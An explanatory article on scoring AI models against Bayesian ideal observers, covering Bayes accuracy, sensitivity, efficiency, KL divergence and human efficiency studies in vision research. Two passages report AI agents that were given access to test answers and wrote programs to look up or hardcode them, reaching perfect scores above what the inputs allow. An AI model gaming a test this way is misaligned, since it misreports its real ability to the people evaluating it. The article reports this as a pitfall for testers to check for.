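# Benchmarking AI against ideal observers instead of human performance

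## What is an ideal observer, and what does it mean to lose information?

An ideal observer is a mathematically defined decision maker that makes the best possible use of its input for one stated task. Vision scientists have used the idea since the 1940s, mainly to find out how much of a person's error comes from a poor stimulus and how much from the person. Testers of AI systems face a similar question when a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) misreads the name on a street sign in a blurred photograph. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the model could have done better. The blur may have left enough of the letters to work out the name, or so little that five names fit equally well, in which case no system could do better than guess or abstain (decline to answer).

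Many tests do not face this difficulty because their images are clean. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) criticizes evaluations of these models for relying on curated datasets and taking reliable visual input for granted. Other tests blur the images and plot how accuracy falls as the blur increases. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer from an image and retrieved text, such as a product page. A model should rely on a clear document when the image is too blurred to make out, but a document that merely contradicts a sharp image should not override it. The study points out that accuracy curves cannot show whether a model weighs the two sources sensibly, so it compares the models with an ideal observer.

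### The four ingredients

*Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2009) explains the definition with the example of a lamp. Somebody sets the lamp to high or low, and the observer has to guess the setting from a single measurement of the light. Measurements fluctuate, so the low setting sometimes gives a higher reading than the high one.

Four things define an ideal observer for this task. The first is the set of possible states of the world, here "high" and "low". The second is a prior, p(s), the probability of each state s before any measurement. The third is a model of how states produce inputs, p(x | s). For the lamp, the reading x is the average brightness of the setting plus bell-curve noise. The fourth is a payoff, the value of each answer in each state, which Kersten and Mamassian write equivalently as a loss to minimise. Changing any of the four gives a different ideal observer,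 so there is no single ideal observer for blurred images in general.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, the probability of each state once the reading is in:

p(s | x) = p(x | s) · p(s) / p(x)

The ideal observer gives the answer with the highest expected payoff under these probabilities. If all right answers have the same payoff and all wrong answers have the same penalty, that answer is the most probable state. For a lamp that is set to high and low equally often, the observer answers "high" if the reading is above a cut-off, which is the point where the two bell curves cross. If the lamp is set to high more often, the cut-off moves down, so a weaker reading is enough. If a false "high" has a larger penalty than a false "low", the cut-off moves up.

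Two pieces of evidence combine in the same way. Suppose an image favours answer A over answer B by four to one, and a document favours B over A by two to one. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and A is favoured by two to one overall. *The Illusion of Grounding* adds the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent.

With the simple payoff, the chance of being right on a particular input equals the posterior probability of the most probable state. The average of that chance over all inputs is the Bayes accuracy, the highest accuracy any system can expect from the available information:

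Bayes accuracy = Σₓ p(x) · maxₛ p(s | x)

Bayes error = 1 − Bayes accuracy

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to test language models on simulated cases. Machine-learning researchers call the rule behind these quantities the Bayes classifier.

An ideal observer still makes mistakes. When the input leaves the answer open, the observer chooses the most probable state, and the chance that it is wrong is the total posterior probability of the other states. Its accuracy also has a floor, because even when the input is uninformative, it can use the prior to name the most common state and be right as often as that state occurs. Current models seem to misjudge this floor. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how far their accuracy would fall as images got worse. Under blur, 23 of 25 open models predicted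 too large a drop, often to zero, although the questions were multiple choice and the models' accuracy fell only to the level of guessing.

### A worked example

A conference judges submissions on two factors, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third factor, r, stands for everything else that affects the decision. It is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, independently of a and b, and it never appears in the input. The conference accepts a submission if a + b + r is at least 2. The task is to predict the decision.

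| Visible | Case | Share of submissions | Chance of acceptance | Best answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | both are 1 | 25% | 1.0 | accepted | 1.0 |
| a and b | exactly one is 1 | 50% | 0.2 | rejected | 0.8 |
| a and b | both are 0 | 25% | 0 | rejected | 1.0 |
| a only | a = 1 | 50% | 0.6 | accepted | 0.6 |
| a only | a = 0 | 50% | 0.1 | rejected | 0.9 |

With a and b visible, Bayes accuracy is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.90, and the 10-percentage-point shortfall from perfect accuracy is due to r.

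Suppose b is now hidden, so the observer sees only a. If a = 1, acceptance is certain when b = 1 and has a 0.2 chance when b = 0, depending on r. Each value of b is equally likely, so the overall chance of acceptance is (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. If a = 0, acceptance requires both b and r, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The best guess is therefore acceptance when a = 1, which is right 60% of the time, and rejection when a = 0, which is right 90% of the time. Bayes accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

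Suppose a model's expected accuracy is 72% after b is hidden. (A model would score this if it always answered "rejected" when a = 0, and answered "accepted" in seven out of ten cases when a = 1.) This is 28 points short of a perfect score. Ten of those points are due to r and another 15 to hiding b, and no model could avoid losing them. The remaining 3 points are due to the model itself. They are its Bayes gap, the amount by which a system's expected accuracy falls short of Bayes accuracy.

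The prior and the payoff matter here as much as they did for the lamp. If b were 1 in only three submissions out of ten, the chance of acceptance for a = 1 would drop to 0.44 and the best answer would be "rejected". If b stayed at even odds but a false "accepted" were penalized twice as heavily as a false "rejected", the best answer for a = 1 would also be "rejected", since a 0.4 chance of a penalty of two is worse than a 0.6 chance of a penalty of one. The optimum is therefore defined only when the tester states both the prior and the payoff.

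The peer-review task in *ProbabilityBench* has the same structure with more parts. Eight quality factors, including novelty, technical validity and clarity, are combined into a weighted score. A hidden adjustment between −5 and 5 is added, and the simulated venue accepts papers that score 11.5 or above, unless they have a serious flaw in validity. The model reads a short memo describing the paper. One version of the memo leaves out novelty, and a harder version leaves out technical validity too. Dai and colleagues can compute the Bayes error exactly for each version, and it rises each time they withhold a factor. They separate this increase from the effect of the hidden adjustment, whose size they can change without changing the memo. The withheld factors correspond to b in the small example, which a better input could supply, and the hidden adjustment corresponds to r, which no version of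 the input supplies.

### Losing information

Information loss is any change to the input that reduces its information about the answer. A change can therefore remove much of an input without losing information in this sense. For example, the *ProbabilityBench* memos contain eight irrelevant fields, such as the month of submission, and deleting them would not change any of the probabilities. Turning the underlying table of attributes into prose also loses nothing, because each value has its own fixed phrase and a reader could recover the table from the memo. Blur, noise, cropping and omission lose information when they affect something relevant to the answer.

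An observer can also lose information without any change in Bayes accuracy. In the acceptance example, suppose b is hidden and r is always 0. The chance of acceptance is then 0.5 if a = 1 and 0 if a = 0, and Bayes accuracy is 0.75. If a is hidden as well, the chance is 0.25 for every submission, and answering "rejected" each time is still right 75% of the time. But the observer can no longer tell certain rejections from submissions with a 50% chance, which matters a lot when deciding whether to abstain.

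What no change to the input can do is add information about the answer. This is the data processing inequality. Let y be the answer, x the original input and z something made from x alone, such as a sharpened version of a blurred photograph. Anyone who holds x can make z for themselves and then do whatever the holder of z would do. So the best use of x is always at least as good as the best use of z. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give the standard formula,

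I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In the acceptance example, a and b together carry about 0.57 bits about the decision (one bit settles an even yes-or-no question) and a alone carries about 0.21. Turgeman and Tirer also prove the version that matters most to a tester: with two possible answers, the Bayes error on the processed input is never lower than on the original.

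Software can turn a blurred image of a number plate into a sharp one by drawing on information it already contains about what number plates look like. An ideal observer with the same background knowledge already has that information in its prior and in its model of how plates produce images, so it gains nothing from the sharpened image.

Processing data before classification can improve a real system's performance, even though the theorem rules this out for an ideal observer. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that has the right form for its task but must estimate the average member of each class from a limited number of examples. They show that for any finite number of examples, some processing step before classification lowers its error rate. Their step projects the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the whole difference between the classes. The estimated averages contain some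 error in every dimension, so dropping dimensions that do not help to separate the classes removes error. The original data still contained everything the classifier needed. So when a model does better on a denoised image, and the denoiser brought in no knowledge that the tester had ruled out, this shows the tester that the model was using the noisy image badly.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern theory began as engineering. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use, and what receiver would carry it out. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the work came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied it to human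 perception, and David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a young assistant professor, developed it into a general theory of how people detect and tell apart sensory stimuli. Their book of 1966 became the classic account of signal detection theory. (The "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imagined impartial judge whose approval settles what is good, is a different idea.)

In 1958, Tanner and Birdsall published a measure called efficiency, which compares an observer's sensitivity with the ideal observer's. A raw score mixes how much information the stimulus made available with how well the observer could use it, and Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, credit efficiency with separating the two. In vision, Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose had already calculated ideal thresholds for seeing a spot of light in the 1940s. Horace Barlow extended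 the approach over the following decades, from photon counting to the perception of symmetric patterns.

In *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, Geisler (1989) then treated early vision as a chain of stages, beginning with the optics and the receptors, and calculated the ideal observer's performance at successive points along it. The drop in performance across a stage measures the information that stage loses. By the data processing inequality, no later stage can recover that information.

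Geisler also answered an objection that had kept many vision researchers away from the theory, which was that ideal observers predict human performance rather poorly. He replied that ideal observers model the physical factors that limit performance and were never models of human performance. If the physics and the calculation are right, a poor fit to human data means that people lose information at some later stage. Someone testing AI systems can give the same reply when a model does worse than the optimum.

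### Three standards for the same answer

A tester can mark an answer about a degraded input against an answer key, a human reference or an ideal observer.

The answer key records the truth, such as what the sign said before the blur or what the committee decided. It is objective and easy to use, and it is usually enough for clean inputs. When information is missing, however, scoring against the key starts to penalise good judgement. If b is hidden in a submission with a = 1, b = 0 and r = 0, the best answer is "accepted", which has probability 0.6, but that answer is wrong according to the key. Scoring against the key can also reward looking up the answers. Dai and colleagues gave some AI agents access to the labelled test cases, and these agents could reach perfect scores, above what the visible information allows, often with programs that looked up the answers. When the researchers scored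 the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below Bayes accuracy. A perfect score on a test with missing information is therefore a reason to check whether the answers leaked.

The human reference is measured human accuracy, agreement or abstention. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) use it to put image distortions on a common scale. Filtering, lowered contrast and noise each have their own units, so the researchers measure how far each one lowers people's accuracy at naming objects, relative to the spread of that accuracy on undistorted images. They sort the conditions into four groups by difficulty, and the hardest group consists of the conditions in which people do no better than chance. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that such images hold little or no recognisable information. That is a reasonable guess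 about what people can recognise, but human accuracy alone cannot show whether the images contain information that some other system could use. In their data, models usually beat people on the easiest images.

The ideal observer does not depend on luck in individual cases or on the eyesight of the people tested. Its practical weakness is that someone has to know or estimate how the world produces inputs, which is hard outside simulations and laboratory tasks.

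### Two meanings of alignment evaluation

Researchers use "alignment" for two different properties of a model, so the choice of standard gets confused with another choice. Xu and colleagues use "model-human alignment" to mean likeness to human judgement. They measure whether a model fails on the same images as people, and whether it gives the same wrong label when both fail. They use agreement between people as the ceiling. The human reference is plainly right for that purpose, since a model that perfectly names objects in pictures that baffle people is less like them.

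In AI safety, the word more often means that a model behaves as its users need it to, which includes being honest about what it cannot know. A user who photographs a medicine label in bad light wants the model to read the dose if the image contains enough information, even if no person could read it. If the image fits two doses equally well, the user needs the model to say it cannot tell, even if most people would confidently read the same wrong number. A test that measures similarity to humans would give the model credit for that wrong number.

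## How is a system scored against an ideal observer?

The Bayes gap, which was 3 points for the model in the conference example, is easy to understand, but it changes with task difficulty and doesn't reflect the model's confidence. Researchers have other measures that address each of these problems, the oldest of which comes from signal detection theory.

### Sensitivity and efficiency

Sensitivity, which researchers write as d' ("d-prime"), describes how well an observer can tell two states apart. If the noise in the lamp example is the same at both settings, then

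d' = (average for high − average for low) / standard deviation of the noise

At d' = 0 the readings are useless. At d' = 2 the two averages are two standard deviations apart.

A tester usually cannot observe the internal readings of a person or a model, but can work out d' from the answers. ASA Standards, the terminology of the Acoustical Society of America, gives the formula

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

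The hit rate is how often the observer answers "high" when the lamp is high, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers "high" when the lamp is low. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d' is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the observer lowers its cut-off for answering "high" so that its hit rate rises to 93% and its false-alarm rate to 31%, d' is still 2 because the observer has the same information. Accuracy drops from 84% to 81% (if both settings are equally common) because the cut-off is in a worse place.

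Language models can move their cut-offs too. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked GPT-5 whether sentences were positive or negative, and warned it that one of the two answers carried a high risk. Its cut-off moved 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations away from the risky answer, with no clear change in d'.

For an observer and an ideal observer that receive the same inputs, the formula for efficiency is

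efficiency = (observer's d' / ideal d')²

Efficiency squares the ratio of the observer's d' to the ideal d' because averaging n independent readings divides the noise by √n, so d' grows with √n. An observer with half the ideal d' does as well as an ideal observer given a quarter of the readings, so its efficiency is 25%. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, a study of how well people read noisy medical scans, accordingly treats efficiency as the fraction of task-relevant information that an observer uses.

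### What happens when the noise doubles

Suppose an observer receives two samples, one with a signal plus noise and the other with noise alone, and has to choose the one with the signal. The noise follows a bell curve. The observer compares two noisy readings, and the noise in their difference is √2 times the noise in either one. Its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. An ideal d' of 2 gives an accuracy of 92%. An observer with a d' of 1 gets 76%, and its efficiency is 25%.

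If the noise doubles, the ideal observer's d' falls to 1. The effect on the other observer's d' depends on why that observer was inefficient. The table compares an observer that ignores three quarters of the readings with one that uses all of them but adds its own noise.

| | Ideal observer | Ignores three quarters of the readings | Adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise: d' | 2 | 1 | 1 |
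| Original noise: accuracy | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| Original noise: efficiency | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Doubled noise: d' | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Doubled noise: accuracy | 76% | 64% | 70% |
| Doubled noise: efficiency | 100% | 25% | 57% |

The observer that ignores readings drops from 76% to 64%, although it uses exactly the same share of the information as before. An ordinary robustness chart would make this look like a weakness under noise, but the ideal observer's accuracy also fell, by 16 points. Falling accuracy alone therefore does not show that a system has started to use its input less well. Accuracy would have to fall below 64% to show that. A score of 58%, for instance, would mean an efficiency of about 8%.

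When the standard deviation of the input noise doubles, the observer with its own noise becomes less accurate but more efficient. Its internal noise initially has three times the variance of the input noise. The doubling quadruples the input variance, so the internal noise matters less. A tester can't tell these two kinds of inefficiency apart by measuring at only one noise level, but Kersten and Mamassian report that experimenters have separated them in people.

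Efficiency is hard to measure when performance is near perfect or near chance, because an observer that makes no errors has no measurable d', and estimating d' near chance takes a very large number of trials. Computer models in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (2020) could reach perfect performance at signal strengths that were hard for people, so the paper weakened the signal until each model did only as well as people, and compared the strengths needed. ASA Standards similarly defines efficiency as the signal-to-noise energy that the ideal detector needs, divided by the energy that the tested detector needs for the same performance. In the example above, the ideal observer reaches 76% with half the signal strength, which is a quarter of the energy, so efficiency is again 25%.

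The two methods agree here because d' is proportional to signal strength for both observers. If d' rises more steeply for one of them, efficiency depends on the performance level at which it is measured, and the tester should report that level with the result.

The formulas also assume that an observer compares its evidence with a cut-off. Some observers may instead choose each answer with roughly the probability that it is right. In the conference example, an observer that knows acceptance has a probability of 0.6 and answers "accepted" 60% of the time is right in only 52% of such cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* points out that the d' an experimenter would calculate for such an observer is only apparent. The low score makes the observer seem to lack information, when it has all the information but chooses badly.

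### The Bayes gap

Many AI tasks do not reduce to a signal and a bell curve. A model that reads a dose from a blurred label may have to choose among dozens of numbers. The Bayes gap still works there, because it needs only the posterior probabilities:

Bayes gap = Σₓ p(x) · [maxₛ p(s | x) − p(model's answer | x)]

A gap of 3 points means that better use of the same inputs would avoid three errors in every hundred answers. This gap is often the most useful number for deciding whether a model is good enough.

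The accuracy gap is a poor guide to how well a model copes with degradation, though. When the noise doubled, the gap for the observer that ignored readings shrank from 16 points to 12, but its efficiency didn't change. A program that always picks the first sample is right half the time, so its gap shrinks from 42 points to 26 even though it never looks at the input. As information disappears, every observer's accuracy approaches that of guessing, so the gaps between observers shrink.

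### Sampled labels and true probabilities

The Bayes gap uses expected accuracy, which credits each answer with its probability of being right. Most tests instead compare each answer with a single recorded outcome, so a system can score above Bayes accuracy by luck. In the conference example with b hidden, the ideal observer will average 75% over many tests of 500 submissions, but its score on any one test will typically be about 2 points above or below that. The model with an expected accuracy of 72% will score above 75% in roughly one test out of sixteen.

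The ideal observer gives the most probable answer, so no system can have higher expected accuracy, even on a single case. If the probability of acceptance is 0.6, the answer "accepted" scores 0.6 and "rejected" scores 0.4, whatever the committee later decides.

Expected accuracy and accuracy against recorded outcomes can rank systems in opposite orders. In one task from Dai and colleagues, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a particular place in an otherwise random file name. If the letter is there, the probability that the worker hid it is 26/27, since a random letter can match by chance. An AI agent without access to the test answers wrote a program that found the right place and agreed with the ideal observer on all 500 test cases. Its expected accuracy was 98.1%, equal to Bayes accuracy, but it scored only 97.8% against the recorded outcomes because some of the matches had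 occurred by chance.

Another agent had the test answers for a different set of 500 cases. Its program used the same rule, plus a list of eleven file names in which the letter had matched by chance. The list raised the program's score against the recorded outcomes to 100%, but its expected accuracy was 96.2%, compared with a Bayes accuracy of 98.2%. The eleven cases account for the whole 2-point shortfall, because on each one the program gives an answer with a 1/27 chance of being right instead of one with a 26/27 chance. Removing the answer file did not expose the program because the list was already in its code.

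A tester with only recorded outcomes can reduce the effect of luck by using a large test, but its size does not protect against leaked answers.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

Accuracy depends only on the answer a model gives. A model that reports a 51% chance of acceptance and one that reports 99% both answer "accepted" and get the same credit. But a user deciding whether to rely on the answer would treat the two reports very differently.

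A common way to score reported probabilities is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A model that gave the true outcome a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a quarter loses 2. Even the ideal observer has some expected loss when the outcome is uncertain. The part above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two possible answers, with true probability p and reported probability q,

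KL = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero only when q equals p. Averaged over inputs, it is the log loss that a model could still avoid by using those inputs better.

For a submission with a = 1 and b hidden, p is 0.6. The ideal observer reports 0.6 and has an expected loss of 0.97 bits. A model that reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.42 bits, of which 0.45 are avoidable. Without the true probability, a tester could not tell how much of the 1.42 bits was avoidable.

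KL and the Bayes gap can rank models differently. The model that reports 0.9 gives the best answer, so its Bayes gap on this input is zero. A model that reports 0.45 answers "rejected" because 0.45 is below one half, and it loses 20 points of accuracy. Its KL is only 0.07 bits, though, because 0.45 is close to 0.6. The Bayes gap matters more when the user must act on every answer, and KL matters more when the user weighs the probability against other evidence.

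KL also detects a failure that is missed by calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The conference accepts 35% of all submissions, so a model that reports 35% every time is perfectly calibrated even though it uses none of the information in its input. Dai and colleagues note that this model's KL equals the mutual information between the input and the answer, which in this example is 0.57 bits when a and b are visible.

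KL's weakness is that the divergence is infinite if a model gives a probability of zero to something that can happen. Dai and colleagues therefore limited all reports to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring. This changed 1,149 of the 42,300 reports in their comparison of 16 models, and 731 of the changed reports came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. That model's average therefore depends partly on the limits the researchers chose.

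### The input optimum and the own-evidence optimum

All the comparisons so far give the ideal observer the whole input. A tester can also measure how well a model uses the evidence it has extracted, by giving the ideal observer only that evidence. The best possible performance can differ greatly between the two cases.

Suppose a model has to estimate a length from an image and a written description, with independent errors. An ideal observer could estimate the length with a standard deviation of 1 from the image and 2 from the text. The model does equally well with the text, but its standard deviation from the image is 4. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. For the ideal observer, this puts 80% of the weight on the image and gives a combined variance of 0.8. For the model, it puts 20% on the image and gives a combined variance of 3.2.

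If the model uses those weights, it combines its evidence perfectly and reaches its own-evidence optimum, but its efficiency relative to the input is still only 25% (0.8 / 3.2, since information is proportional to one over the variance for estimates of this kind). Copying the ideal observer's weights would raise the model's variance to 10.4, because 80% of the weight would go to its poor reading of the image.

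A shortfall from the input optimum shows that the model loses information between the input and the answer, but not where. A shortfall from the own-evidence optimum shows that at least part of the loss comes from how the model combines or reports what it extracted. The model in the example needs better image reading, and training it to weigh its sources differently would make it worse. If it instead read both sources well but gave too much weight to the wrong one, better image reading would help little until the weighting changed.

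Geisler made the same kind of distinction in vision by placing the ideal observer after successive stages of the eye. *The equivalence of a human observer and an ideal observer* (He, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) applies it to people who read medical images. Its "equivalent ideal observer" makes optimal use of the information left after the display, the eye and the mind have degraded the image. The paper hypothesises that trained radiologists behave like this observer. If so, a radiologist can be at the own-evidence optimum and still miss a tumour that the image contained enough information to detect.

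Researchers can compute the input optimum without testing the model. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) calculated it from the known signals and noise statistics, and compared a neural network's sensitivity with it. The own-evidence optimum has to be derived from the model's behaviour. For example, *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) derives it from the variance of each model's answers with the image alone and with the text alone.

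That makes it a less secure standard. A model could beat it by extracting more from an image when the image comes with text, whereas nothing can beat the input optimum on average. The behavioural estimate can also be wrong. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) dropped a comparison of this kind from one experiment after the prediction built from each model's own prior and evidence failed a calibration check.

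Confidence ratings can also be used to measure how well a model uses its own evidence. Servajean and Servajean had models choose between two answers and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They then calculated meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. The ratio of meta-d' to the model's actual d' is 1 if the model, when rating its confidence, uses all the information evident in its answers.

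On the sentiment task, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both had a d' of 3.24, but their confidence ratios were 0.86 and 0.69. They could tell positive from negative sentences equally well, but GPT-5's ratings made better use of that ability. On another task, detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d' was 2.84 and DeepSeek's was 1.26, so GPT-5's answers reflected about five times as much information (the square of the ratio of the d' values). The confidence ratios were 0.83 and 0.71, a difference too uncertain to count as meaningful. A tester who looked only at these ratios would have missed most of the difference between the models on this task. Neither figure measures how far the models were from the input optimum. That would require calculating how well the sentences themselves reveal a missing word.

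Meta-d' works only for choices between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that applying the formula to open-ended questions makes d' and meta-d' depend on the same table of right and wrong answers, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the study, then replaced it with the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. That measure does not assume bell curves, but it still depends on correct marking. Cacioli's automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it missed right answers inside longer sentences. After he corrected the marking, the model that had ranked first for informative confidence fell to third out of four.

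## How far do people fall short of the ideal observer?

When researchers add noise to pictures and compare people with the ideal observer, human efficiency ranges from about 1% to 70%. People do best when they judge something simple, such as whether one area has more dots than another. They do much worse at recognising objects, letters and words, although they have practised those tasks for most of their lives.

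### Dots, shapes, letters and words

Ideal performance is easy to calculate for the dot task in Barlow's *The efficiency of detecting changes of density in random dot patterns* (1978). A computer scatters dots at random, and the viewer has to detect extra dots in one area. The ideal observer counts the dots there. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a count that averages 100 dots varies by about 10, and adding 20 dots gives an ideal d' of about 2. Barlow's viewers reached efficiencies of about 50%, which means they did as well as an ideal observer that counted only half the dots. If viewers had to choose which of two patterns had the extra dots, this would lower accuracy from 92% to 84%. In *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density* (1981), van Meeteren and Barlow varied the density in bars across the image.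 Efficiency could reach 50% with a single bar, but it fell as the number of bars increased.

Burgess, Wagner and colleagues (1981), in *Efficiency of human visual signal discrimination*, tested people on faint patterns in noisy images when they knew the exact pattern in advance. The ideal observer for this task multiplies the image by a copy of the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. A larger total is stronger evidence for the pattern. According to Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, people's efficiency in the 1981 work reached around 70% for a patch with a few stripes.

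Tjan and colleagues measured how well people recognise solid objects. Each image showed a wedge, cone, cylinder or pyramid in noise, from one of eight viewpoints. The researchers adjusted the contrast until the viewer named the object correctly 79% of the time. Their ideal observer held noise-free copies of all 32 views. It calculated how probable the noisy image was given each view, added up these probabilities across each object's eight views, and chose the object with the highest total. No formula gives this observer's accuracy, so the researchers simulated it on a computer to find the contrast at which it was also right 79% of the time.

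The two participants, who also wrote the paper, had average efficiencies between 2.7% for line drawings and 7.8% for small silhouettes. They needed roughly three to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer. The line drawings gave the ideal observer more information than the shaded pictures did, but people used a smaller share of it. The small silhouettes were among the pictures for which people needed the most contrast, but people used the information in them most efficiently. Neither result would show up in a ranking of the pictures by human difficulty alone.

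On letters, the same two people reached an efficiency of 12% to 16%. *Why use noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) reports a similar efficiency, close to 10%, which changed only fivefold as letter height changed 600-fold. In *Feature detection and letter identification*, Pelli, Burns and colleagues (2006) tested people aged 3 to 68 on many alphabets, including Armenian, Arabic and Chinese characters. After about 3,000 trials, newcomers to an alphabet identified its letters as accurately as fluent readers. Efficiency depended mostly on the complexity of the shapes, and halved when complexity doubled.

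Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, report an efficiency of about 1% for identifying a printed or spoken word, compared with 20% for detecting a brief tone or a small striped patch. This is probably because people detect the parts of a word separately. An ideal observer combines weak evidence from every part, so it can identify a word even when it can't identify any of the letters. Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003), in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, explain that someone who has to detect each part independently loses more of this advantage the more parts there are. According to *Grouping in object recognition*, people still detect the parts separately after reading a billion letters.

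Researchers have measured efficiency on many other visual tasks. *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995) and *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers* (Gold, Bennett and Sekuler, 1999) both collect earlier results. *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms* (Harris and Parker) studies how people perceive depth from the small differences between the two eyes' views.

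| Task | Human efficiency | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the average of a scatter plot | 60% | Braje and colleagues |
| Naming letters reduced to a band of coarse detail | 42% | Braje and colleagues |
| Judging whether a pattern is symmetric | 25% | Braje and colleagues |
| Seeing a step in depth, fewer than 30 dots | about 20% | Harris and Parker |
| Seeing a step in depth, many dots | 2% or less | Harris and Parker |
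| Recognising thick wire shapes | 10% to 20% | Gold and colleagues |
| Recognising facial expressions | 9% | Gold and colleagues |

The 42% efficiency for filtered letters is far above the figures for ordinary letters. Filtering probably removes detail that the ideal observer would have used and people would not, so the ideal observer's performance drops more than theirs. Degrading an image can therefore raise human efficiency while lowering human accuracy.

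Filtering can also make a task impossible for people. Gold and colleagues showed members of their laboratory ten familiar faces, filtered to one narrow band of detail at a time. One person could identify the faces in only one of the seven bands, and another in only two, while the ideal observer could identify them in all seven.

### How experiments find the cause

A person can lose information in several ways. Their nervous system responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image, which is called internal noise. Their template, the pattern they look for, may match the signal poorly. They may be uncertain where the signal will appear or what form it will take, and so have to watch for many possibilities. They may also have a wrong prior, meaning they expect some answers more often than those answers occur.

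To measure internal noise, experimenters ask how much noise they would have to add to the picture to have the same effect. Pelli and Farell describe this equivalent-noise method. Let E be the signal energy a person needs, N the noise in the picture and N_eq the person's internal noise, expressed as an equivalent amount of picture noise. Experiments with many kinds of stimuli fit a straight line:

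E = k · (N + N_eq)

The slope k is the energy needed per unit of noise. Two measurements are enough to fix the line, one on a blank background (E₀) and one in strong noise (E). From these,

N_eq = N · E₀ / (E − E₀)

efficiency without internal noise = E_ideal / (E − E₀)

Suppose a person needs 2 units of energy on a blank background and 12 when the picture has 10 units of noise, and the ideal observer needs 1 unit in the same noise. The person's internal noise is then equivalent to 2 units of picture noise. Their ordinary efficiency is 1/12, or 8%, and without the internal noise it would be 1/10, or 10%. Removing the internal noise would hardly help this person, because most of the loss comes from how they use the picture.

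Tjan and colleagues found that internal noise explained little of the loss for objects. With shaded pictures, efficiency was 3.3% overall and 3.7% after they allowed for internal noise. Harris and Parker likewise attribute almost all the loss in depth perception to incomplete use of the available information. By contrast, Pelli and Farell cite an efficiency of only 0.2% for detecting fine stripes without added noise, and attribute most of that loss to internal noise. An efficiency figure therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how much noise the picture contained.

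To test for uncertainty, Tjan and colleagues changed the information available to the ideal observer. In the main experiment, the objects always appeared in the same place, and the ideal observer used their exact position. When the researchers instead placed small silhouettes at any of up to 1,000 positions, the ideal observer's threshold energy doubled while the human threshold stayed the same, so human efficiency doubled. People had evidently never used the exact position. Tjan and colleagues also tried a simpler decision rule, which picks the best-matching single view instead of adding up the eight views of each object. It reached 95% efficiency, so a person using it would lose little efficiency.

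The equivalent-noise method can't distinguish a poor template from internal noise that grows with the input, because both steepen the line in the same way. Experimenters can separate the two by repeating trials. For example, *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 images were the first 25 in a new order. Someone with a poor template but no internal noise would give the same answers both times, including the same wrong ones, whereas internal noise would make some answers differ. The shares of matching and correct answers together give the ratio of internal noise to noise from the image. If the two are equal, the total variance is twice what the image alone produces, which halves efficiency.

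*Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning* (Gold, Bennett and Sekuler, 1999) used both methods to find out what changes with practice. People trained to identify ten unfamiliar faces in noise and, separately, ten abstract textures. Their performance rose by up to 400% over several days. The slope of the line fell, while the equivalent noise stayed the same. Four other people then saw each noisy face twice. They also became more accurate with practice, but at the same level of accuracy their answers were no more consistent than before. So practice had improved how they used the pictures, not their internal noise. The samples were tiny, with two people in each training task, but the faces and the textures gave the same result.

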